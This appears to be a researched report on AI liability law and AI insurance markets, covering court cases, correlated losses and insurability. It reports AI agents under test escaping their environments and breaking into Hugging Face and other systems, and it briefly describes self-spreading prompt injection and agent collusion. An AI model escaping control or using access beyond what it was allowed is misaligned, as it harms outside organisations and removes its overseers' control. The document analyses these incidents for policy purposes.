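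Businesses have to rely on contracts and national liability laws. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have given more procedural protection to people bringing non-contractual claims over harm from AI. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. This came shortly after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI rules in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

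### What American courts have decided

American liability law comes mostly from state courts, so it can vary by state. As of 2024, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Courts can impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They might extend this category to advanced AI, but they are usually reluctant to expand it.

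The best-known ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking to a chatbot on the company's Character.AI service. A federal court in Florida refused the defendants' request to dismiss the case, as Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial*. The court allowed Garcia to treat the chatbot as a product because her complaint concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. It also declined to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds.

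The court's treatment of Google may matter more to AI developers. Garcia alleged that the language model underlying the chatbot was built at Google and made the product defective. The court accepted that these allegations could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. On this reasoning, a victim who cannot collect from a small start-up may be able to sue the much richer company whose model the start-up used.

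But the court ruled only that the claims could proceed, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The companies agreed to settle this and related cases in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective, whether it caused the death or whether the companies should have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that most viable claims end in settlements, which slows the development of the law. The cost of a settlement can still deter other developers, though the parties have not disclosed the terms of this one.

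### The agent break-ins of 2026

Garcia's case concerned what a chatbot wrote to a user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were active there for about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, and that the incident did not affect its other customer-facing services. OpenAI's agents also allegedly entered or probed other organisations' systems, including the software library RubyGems and Australian government websites. Anthropic and Google have reported similar incidents of unauthorised access.

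Hugging Face would have a strong argument that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the main model involved had reduced safeguards. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical test in which a model's computer worm escapes and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer in that case could be liable for negligence. The agents' choice of target may have surprised OpenAI, but an attack on someone outside the company was a fairly obvious danger.

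Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST claims that it was itself harmed because it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. This harm is much less direct than the harm to Hugging Face, and the court may have to decide whether it gives LASST a right to sue. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

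LASST relies on California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. The computer-crime law mostly covers people who act knowingly, so the court may also have to decide whether a company acts knowingly when its software does something without instructions. LASST argues that developers cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Florida's attorney general has separately sued to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

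California's attorney general sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, a legal wrong that harms the community. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though this does not mean 80 successful attacks. California wants court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total, but an order restricting how OpenAI develops its models would probably cost the company far more.

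None of the remedies reported in the three cases would compensate Hugging Face. The company may have good reasons not to sue, and it worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, but liability does little to deter other developers if nobody sues. The new European directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because companies can't claim under it. Smaller harms are even less likely to reach a court. National Law Review mentions an AI system that cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up a waiting list, and few people would hire a lawyer over a cancelled reservation.

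The courts have not yet tested any of these allegations. But OpenAI had publicly described the July attack as a "warning shot" by the time of the next alleged incident, so it will find it harder to call later incidents unforeseeable. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

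## How one AI failure can cause losses across the economy

The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 broke into or probed a handful of organisations, with no reported damage to the wider economy. To do that kind of damage, an AI failure would have to hurt thousands of firms at about the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this could happen. Many firms may depend on one supplier, which then fails. The same outside event may hurt unrelated firms. Or agents may interact and cause harm that none would have caused alone.

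Insurers call this accumulation risk, because claims from a single cause accumulate across many policies. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, so his employer benefits when businesses worry about uninsured losses. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new products.

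People outside AIUC share the basic worry. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, also concludes that one failure could hit several industries because so many organisations use the same models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists five ways AI could make losses accumulate across different kinds of insurance. RAND's work is not fully independent of AIUC's, because Sasha Romanosky, one of the two researchers Hinton (2026) credits in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

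### Why correlation matters

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million to an AI failure in a given year. Together, they will lose an average of $1 billion a year. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one firm doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the standard deviation of the total (how far it typically strays from its average) is about $0.1 billion. In most years, the total will be between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion, which makes planning easy.

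If the failures have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that two firms always fail together, the average loss is still $1 billion, but the standard deviation rises to about $3.15 billion. For n firms, the standard deviation is s√(n + n(n−1)ρ), where s is the standard deviation of one firm's loss (about $1 million here) and ρ is the correlation. Because n(n−1) grows much faster than n, even a weak correlation has a large effect when there are many firms. With 10,000 firms and a correlation of 0.1, n(n−1)ρ is about 1,000 times as large as n.

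Adding more firms makes the total more predictable, relative to its size, only if their losses are independent:

| Firms | Average total loss | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10m | $10m | $33m |
| 10,000 | $1bn | $0.1bn | $3.15bn |
| 1,000,000 | $100bn | $1bn | $315bn |

Total losses can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation three times the average means that losses are small in most years and very large in a few. For example, a correlation of 0.1 could come from a shared fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and hits about 32% of the firms when it does. Losses would then be about $32 billion in a year with the fault and about $0.7 billion in a year without it.

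Past losses are then a poor guide to future ones. There is an 82% chance that 20 years of records would contain no bad year. Anyone who relied on those records would underestimate the average loss by about 30% and have no evidence that a $32 billion year was possible.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real correlation. Trout and colleagues point out that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents relies on the same models, cloud companies or tools. But people in the insurance market treat correlated losses differently from large single ones. Aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, another of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They can't price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

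### When a shared supplier fails

Most companies that use agents rent the computers and the underlying model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing, storage and networking that agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of model development.

The 80% figure comes from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, so it may be out of date. Trout and colleagues also describe it as a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another. These can differ a lot because one customer might spend heavily on a single agent while another runs thousands of cheap ones. The figure is good evidence that a few developers dominate, but it does not show how many firms would lose money if one of those developers failed.

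A supplier can cause widespread losses without being attacked. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues estimate that the crash cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. AI developers also change their products constantly. In 2025, OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar change to a model that helps hundreds of banks approve loans could skew their decisions before anyone noticed.

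Small suppliers can cause as much loss as large ones if enough firms use their tools, but they are much less able to pay for it. In the invented example, the shared fault cost $32 billion. Anthropic had about four times that in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but a start-up whose software connects agents to payment systems might have only a few million dollars. Trout and colleagues describe a vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked sensitive customer data. Security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind, and criminals did not exploit them at scale.

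A failure at one model developer is less dangerous than the 80% figure suggests, for two reasons. Each developer maintains several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most companies that build applications also keep another developer's model as a backup. If Anthropic's models stopped responding, many applications could switch to OpenAI's or Google's.

If three developers had equal shares of the work and one went down, the other two would each suddenly have to handle 50% more. Trout and colleagues note that model developers do not yet have cloud companies' proven record of staying online under stress.

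Backups are also designed mainly for outages. A failing agent often appears to work normally while producing plausible but wrong answers. A backup that takes over only when the main model stops answering would not start in that case. A faulty model that approved fraudulent invoices for a month could do more damage than one that was offline for a day.

An outage may still be expensive if firms no longer know how to work without AI. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes what the insurer Allianz Commercial calls "AI-dependency loss". In these cases, a problem unrelated to AI, such as a flooded data centre, lasts longer or costs more because the business relies on AI and has no adequate fallback. For example, a hospital that had replaced its scheduling staff with AI agents would find it hard to bring the staff back on the day of an outage.

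Liability may do little to make AI vendors prevent such losses. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that contracts frequently limit what vendors owe, which leaves their customers with the cost. Customers have reasons to keep backups, but each has little reason to avoid the most popular vendor. For example, a bank that picks the same model as every other bank makes a simultaneous failure slightly worse for all of them but pays nothing extra.

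### One cause, many victims

Firms can also suffer losses at the same time without sharing a supplier, because AI models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, and some attacks work on many of them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. If those instructions tell the agent to forward the email to other agents, the attack can spread by itself. Trout and colleagues also mention attacks that corrupt the training data of several developers, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

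So far, researchers have shown only that such attacks are possible. None had persisted or caused a major loss when Trout and colleagues published their findings in July 2026, which they attribute partly to fast patching. Developers rebuild large parts of their systems every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to do damage than asbestos had in buildings. But frequent updates can also introduce new flaws, and they protect only the firms that install them.

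A new model can endanger even firms that do not use AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The danger came from the model's skill rather than a malfunction, because criminals with the same ability could attack almost anyone's computer.

Anthropic initially restricted access to the model so that defenders could fix their software first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. This is encouraging evidence that a warning can reduce a shared risk. But defenders had this warning only because the first developer to reach that level of capability chose to restrict access, and a later developer might not.

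Trout and colleagues also list court rulings as a cause of losses at many companies at once. If an appeal court decides that companies are liable for whatever their AI agents promise customers, thousands of companies and their insurers immediately owe more money. RAND found that American lawsuits over AI are concentrated on intellectual property, where a single decision about training data could affect most developers.

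A ruling like this can be as serious for insurers as a cyberattack, but it doesn't destroy anything. It moves a loss from the victims to the companies responsible, as liability is supposed to do. It becomes an economic problem only if it bankrupts useful firms or leaves others unable to buy insurance. Estimates of accumulated insurance claims can therefore overstate the harm to society, or understate it when victims have no insurance.

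### When agents set each other off

The third route is failure by groups of agents, which can happen without a shared supplier or a common outside cause. Trout and colleagues use a taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues that divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to fit their actions together, as the hospital purchasing agents do when they create a drug shortage. Conflict occurs when agents have incompatible goals. For example, two delivery companies' agents might keep outbidding each other for the same lorries until neither company makes a profit. Collusion occurs when agents work together against the interests of their users or of society, for example by keeping prices high.

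Losses can grow when one AI agent's failure causes others to fail. Suppose each failure causes R more, on average. Those R failures lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1/(1−R). That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the failures can keep growing until there are no more agents to affect.

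The danger is hard to judge from small incidents because the average chain of failures grows much faster as R approaches 1. Moving R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a failure to the average chain, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. As firms connect more agents to each other, R could rise for years with little visible effect. Reducing R can also prevent many failures. If firewalls between companies cut R from 0.9 to 0.45, the average chain shrinks from ten failures to fewer than two. Trout and colleagues propose such firewalls, and "circuit breakers" that would slow down or isolate groups of agents when they behave strangely.

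There is some evidence, though not much, that real agents behave this way. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then apparently found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Nobody designed this loop, and it did no great harm.

In a 2026 experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, the same scam targeted two agents, and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident that the system they were overseeing was safe. Their agreement caused no loss in this case because both were right, but it suggests that a second agent is a weaker safeguard than it looks. If two agents each miss 10% of scams, both will miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but 10% when the second always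 copies the first.

As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no multi-agent failure that had persisted for long or caused a catastrophic loss. The break-in at Hugging Face that month doesn't change this much, since it reportedly exposed little customer content. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study multi-agent failures full-time. Large losses would be hard to miss even with so few people looking, but early signs of trouble could have gone unnoticed.

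Liability is especially hard to establish when AI agents cause harm by interacting, because victims may be unable to show who was responsible. Teubner described this problem as network risk. By contrast, a court can usually trace a faulty software update to the company that issued it, such as CrowdStrike.

### AI in financial markets

Such chains can easily start in trading, because programs react to prices and move them with their own trades. Trout and colleagues compare what agents might do elsewhere to bank runs and flash crashes, like the one in 2010. They also imagine an agent at JP Morgan Chase dealing with one at Goldman Sachs, where neither bank controls both agents.

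The simplest danger is herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. For example, 100 funds might use AI agents that sell once the market has fallen by a set amount, and each fund's selling might push prices down by another 0.1%. If the funds' limits are spread evenly, so that one more fund sells for every 0.2% fall, bad news that takes 2% off the market will lead 20 funds to sell, for a total fall of 4%.

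If all 100 funds use the same model and its limit is set to sell after a 2% fall, they all sell together and the market falls by 12%. This happens because the funds have become more alike, not because they are larger or more reckless. If the shared limit were 3%, the same bad news would trigger no sales and the market would fall by only 2%. Like the shared fault in the earlier example, a common model can therefore make markets calmer on most days and much worse on a few.

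Real markets have defences that this example leaves out. Other investors may buy when prices look too low, and stock exchanges can halt trading to give people time to think. A fall in prices also need not reduce output. If a fund sells cheaply and prices recover an hour later, the buyer gains what the fund lost. The rest of the economy suffers if the fall bankrupts lenders or stops them from lending, as happened in 2008.

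Trading agents could also learn to collude without exchanging a message. Suppose two dealers' agents both buy a bond at $99 and sell it at $101. If one offers a better price and the other matches it within a second, both earn less and neither gains customers. Agents that learn from their own profits might therefore stop competing on price. Every investor would then pay a little more for each trade.

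That harm would be widespread, but it would not lead to further and further losses, and the dealers could afford to compensate for it. However, it would be hard to prove that they did anything wrong when no human agreed to fix a price.

### Can $100 billion of damage cost trillions?

Trout and colleagues claim that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Most of that loss would come from the reaction to the disaster, as insurers suddenly withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, governments clamped down and investors pulled their money out.

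Trout and colleagues put American output at about $30 trillion a year, so a total loss of $3 trillion over five years would be about 2% of output in that period. That would be a bad recession but not an economic collapse.

But it is still about 30 times the direct damage, and the evidence for such a large multiple is weak. Trout and colleagues say that losses in the trillions are plausible if AI disasters are "anything like" the imagined cyberattacks in two studies from 2014 and 2015. They do not model an AI disaster themselves. One of the studies concerned an attack on the American power grid. A blackout stops factories and shops directly, while a fault in an AI model might leave most of them running.

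The paper's summary applies the loss to the United States, but its later discussion of the cyber scenarios refers to North America and Europe together. Its figures for the attacks of 11 September 2001 imply a total cost of only about 2.7 times that of the deaths and property damage, although government help kept the total down. At the same ratio, $100 billion of damage would lead to a total cost of about $270 billion.

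AI could be worse. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT launched. If a disaster destroyed confidence in AI, many people who had never used it would lose savings, and firms might cancel projects. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that disappointing profits could also end the boom. If the boom was going to end anyway, the disaster would only have made it end sooner.

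Current losses are far below this scale. IT-Online reports that, according to Allianz Commercial, AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, though Allianz thinks much of the exposure does not show up in confirmed claims. A rare shared failure would not appear in those figures until it happened, so they are stronger evidence about ordinary accidents than about disasters. The several-trillion estimate is best read as a possible worst case with no assigned probability.

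Even a much smaller multiple would matter for liability. A court might order the developer to pay for the $100 billion of direct damage, but it would be unlikely to compensate a builder who lost his job because investors panicked. The hypothetical developer, facing $100 billion in liability, spends only about $0.69 billion on care. If the full cost to society were $3 trillion, the ideal spending would be about $4.1 billion, which would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to about 0.03%. The developer would therefore take far too little care even if it could pay everything the court awarded.

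## How much loss insurers can cover

A developer that owes $100 billion in damages could pay more of that sum if insurers had agreed to cover part of it. Insurance can also make a firm more careful, because an insurer can charge a reckless customer more or refuse to cover it. But so far, insurers have knowingly taken on very little of the risk from AI.

### What makes a risk insurable

A home insurer with 100,000 customers can use decades of records to estimate how many will have a fire next year, though it can't know which ones. It can therefore charge each customer slightly more than the average loss and keep some capital (its own money) for bad years.

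*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists the standard conditions that make a risk easier to insure. The insurer needs many similar, independent cases. Losses should be accidental, with a clear time, place, amount and cause. The insurer must be able to calculate the chance of a loss, and customers must be able to afford the premium. The largest possible loss must also be limited, because a single claim bigger than the insurer's capital would leave all its other customers without cover.

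House fires meet nearly all of these conditions, but AI does much worse. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, applies a nine-part test by Baruch Berliner that insurers have used for more than four decades. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, fails three parts outright and has difficulty meeting five more. CSIS takes this count from a 2025 publication of the Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund.

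### The conditions that AI breaks

An insurer's ability to cover very large losses depends most on whether the losses are independent. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million to an AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering all the firms pays out about $1 billion a year, and $1.3 billion covers the claims in almost every year. It therefore needs about $0.3 billion of capital on top of the premiums. If the firms share a fault that has a 1% chance of hitting about 32% of them, the insurer needs about $31 billion of capital to survive a year in which the fault hits.

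Suppose investors demand an extra 8% a year for putting that capital at risk. Leaving out the insurer's running costs, each firm's premium is about $102,000 if failures are independent and about $348,000 if the firms share the fault, even though the average payout per firm is about $100,000 in both cases. Many firms would refuse to pay $348,000, so correlated failures can make insurance unaffordable even when insurers have enough money to provide it.

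An insurer might choose customers that use different AI vendors so that their losses are less likely to occur together. This may help less than expected because systems from different vendors can share weaknesses, according to a University of St. Gallen study described in Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. The study relied on 50 interviews, 36 of them with managers at Zurich, the insurer that commissioned it, so it is better evidence of what insurers fear than of how often AI systems fail together.

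Insurers also have few useful records. IT-Online reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but a count of incidents doesn't measure the losses they caused. The records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for three years, agents would complete tasks about 500 times as long as those in the oldest records.

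AI's part in losses is also difficult to identify, according to Allianz Commercial, and insurers may record an AI loss as an ordinary cyber or product liability claim. That makes it harder to build the records of AI losses that insurers lack.

Customers also know more about their AI systems than insurers do. Eling, Jia and Wang warn in *Insights* of adverse selection, where the firms with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy cover, and of moral hazard, where firms take less care once they are insured. An insurer could inspect each system, but inspections cost money and a developer can change its model a week later.

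Businesses want insurance for AI losses, so demand is not the obstacle. Eling and colleagues report a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who decide on business insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for cover specific to generative AI, and two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, though, and an extra 10% would fall far short of paying for the capital in the shared-fault example.

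### Which AI losses Eling considers insurable

Eling's 2026 study, *Understanding AI risk*, distinguishes AI losses that insurers can manage from those that are much harder to cover. According to Homeland Security News Wire, he reviewed earlier research and four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. He considers operational errors insurable if their causes are clear and the losses limited. He also considers some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI manageable.

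Losses are harder to insure when a failure hits many organisations at once, when responsibility is unclear, or when the scenario is extreme and has little historical data. For example, an insurer could probably cover a shop whose agent orders 10,000 umbrellas instead of 100, but it would struggle to cover every shop using the same model if their agents all made that mistake on the same day.

The databases are better evidence that insurers need to be cautious than that any particular price is right. Recorded incidents and cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against treating these rates as estimates of insured losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. In one database, physical harm was more than twice as common in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. This doesn't prove that oversight prevents injuries,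 because the unsupervised group may include more systems that can physically injure people, such as driverless cars, and fewer chatbots.

Eling recommends narrow cover, low limits, prices based on imagined scenarios, and checks on how customers test and supervise their systems. His division seems sound because it follows from the basic conditions of insurance. But he also contributed to the Geneva Association's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), so the academic agreement on this subject comes partly from the same few people.

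### Silent coverage

Most insurance that now covers AI does so unintentionally, through policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. This is called silent coverage. If a badly programmed factory robot injures a visitor, the factory's general liability insurer may have to pay, just as it would if a forklift driver had caused the injury.

More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to an Aon estimate in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS credits the same figure to AIUC's report, which three Aon employees co-wrote, so both articles are probably citing one estimate. The figure describes only insured risk and does not show how much AI risk is uninsured.

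Silent coverage can compensate victims, but it does little to make firms careful. If a hospital pays the same premium whether or not it tests its AI scheduling agent, the insurance gives it no reason to run the tests.

Insurers may not realize how much risk they hold. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported mature rules for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues see a disconnect between these findings, though a business could manage a simple chatbot well without having mature rules for agents.

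### The new exclusions

Some insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk unit that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, the form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, according to aicentral. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to products and completed work.

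Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for defamation and seeking more than $110 million, alleging that an AI search summary invented a government lawsuit against it. If a smaller company faced the same claim over its own chatbot, either of the first two forms could remove its insurance cover.

The exclusions are widely available, but it is less clear how widely insurers use them. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number as "in force". But filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. The insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that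 it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. The filings show that insurers want the option, but they don't measure how many businesses have lost cover.

The wording of an AI exclusion can matter as much as whether a policy has one. Some policies exclude claims "for" a particular kind of AI loss, while others exclude any claim "arising out of" AI output, which is broader. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to draft a safety checklist and a wall later falls on someone. Under the "arising out of" wording, the insurer might refuse to pay even if the checklist had little to do with the accident.

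Exclusions leave a business that uses AI to pay for accidents itself, which gives it more reason to be careful if it has plenty of assets. A business with few assets could not pay much anyway, so exclusions make it only slightly more careful, and its victims lose the insurer's money. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes, and it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

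### Policies written for AI

A business that loses its silent coverage can sometimes buy a policy designed for AI. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The start-up Armilla AI offers warranties on how well a model performs, and the Chinese insurer PICC is testing a policy for claims over AI-generated content.

These policies may not fit agents well. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. An agent that finds a new use for its tools could fall outside its declared purpose, and the black-box exclusion could apply to most advanced models.

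The largest known policy for an AI developer, OpenAI's reported $300 million of AI cover, is not much bigger. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, relaying the Financial Times, attributes the figure to a person familiar with the policy. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. A captive can set money aside for victims before a disaster, which is better than relying on what the firm has left afterwards. But this is self-insurance, so it doesn't increase the total OpenAI can pay.

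Developers would apparently buy far more insurance if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He benefits if people think AI insurance is scarce, but the small limits that other insurers offer support his claim.

A small policy can still be useful. Insurers often test a system before covering it, which gives investors and regulators an outside opinion of its safety.

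### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1, the document for its share offering, public on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic doubts insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, and says it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also warns, in its summary of risks, that its contractual protections may be insufficient.

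This is a striking admission, but companies write these sections partly to protect themselves. Under American law, investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its offering document. IT-Online reports that Allianz is already tracking claims from shareholders who accuse companies of misleading them about AI. Listing an unlikely risk has little downside, so lawyers tend to include it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

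Anthropic's list of risks is long even by that standard. Its September draft gave about 80 of 261 pages to risks, or 31%, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, gave about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%. Legal caution is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since both companies face the same law. But most of those pages have nothing to do with insurance, and the warning about insurers does not put a figure on "catastrophic" or estimate the likelihood of such an incident. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic considers the gap possible, but whether the gap exists depends on how much money insurers have.

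### Where the money runs out

The table compares five sizes of loss with five sources of money. Investors in catastrophe bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Reinsurers insure other insurers. An insurer's surplus is its assets minus what it expects to owe. The figures for these last three sources are approximate totals for 2025.

Each cell gives the share of the loss that the source could pay if every dollar went to that one disaster.

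| Loss | Munich Re's AI policy ($50m) | OpenAI's reported AI cover ($300m) | Catastrophe bonds (about $60bn) | Global reinsurance capital (about $750bn) | US property-casualty surplus (about $1.1tn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | 50% | all | all | all | all |
| $1bn | 5% | 30% | all | all | all |
| $100bn | 0.05% | 0.3% | 60% | all | all |
| $1tn | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 6% | 75% | all |
| $10tn | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.6% | 7.5% | 11% |

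A $100 million loss would exhaust the Munich Re policy, and a $1 billion loss would exhaust OpenAI's reported cover. A $100 billion loss would be too large for the bond market to cover, and a $1 trillion loss would exceed global reinsurance capital. The last three columns add up to about $1.9 trillion, which counts some companies twice because they are both insurers and reinsurers. Even that total would cover less than a fifth of a $10 trillion loss.

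In practice, the money would run out much sooner. Catastrophe bonds mostly cover storms and earthquakes, so they would pay almost nothing after an AI disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes new bonds to cover AI disasters. Insurers and reinsurers also need their capital for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. If reinsurers risked 5% of their capital on one AI disaster, they could pay about $38 billion.

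Anthropic's statement is therefore almost certainly right about a $10 trillion disaster and very probably right about a $1 trillion one. The industry has enough money to cover a $100 billion disaster but would be unlikely to commit so much of it to one risk. It could easily pay for a $1 billion disaster, and cover is missing mainly because insurers can't price the risk with confidence.

Insurers also owe only what they have agreed to pay, however much capital they hold. A developer with $300 million of cover would have to pay $700 million of a $1 billion claim itself, which OpenAI and Anthropic could both do. For a $100 billion claim, it would have to pay $99.7 billion, nearly all of the roughly $100 billion in liquid funds that OpenAI reportedly had in September.

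Silent coverage could cost insurers more than any policy they sell to a developer. In the earlier example, the shared fault costs about 3,200 firms $10 million each. If each firm has an ordinary policy that covers the loss up to $1 million, insurers owe $3.2 billion, more than ten times OpenAI's reported cover. The firms bear the other $28.8 billion.

### Whether the market will catch up

The insurers who told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies may face liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars specialise in AI risks, so they, like AIUC, have a commercial interest in such warnings. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, replied to critics who call the warnings overblown that businesses can't adopt AI unless they know someone has measured and managed the risk, which may be true but also promotes AIUC's business.

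Abraham and Sharkey (2026) make the most optimistic academic argument in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Policies that don't mention AI already cover some of it. With cyber risk, too, insurers first covered it under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and then sold separate policies. Dedicated cyber cover also started tiny, and it grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also advise treating each kind of AI liability separately. An insurer that can't price copyright claims, for example, might still be able to cover injuries caused by robots.

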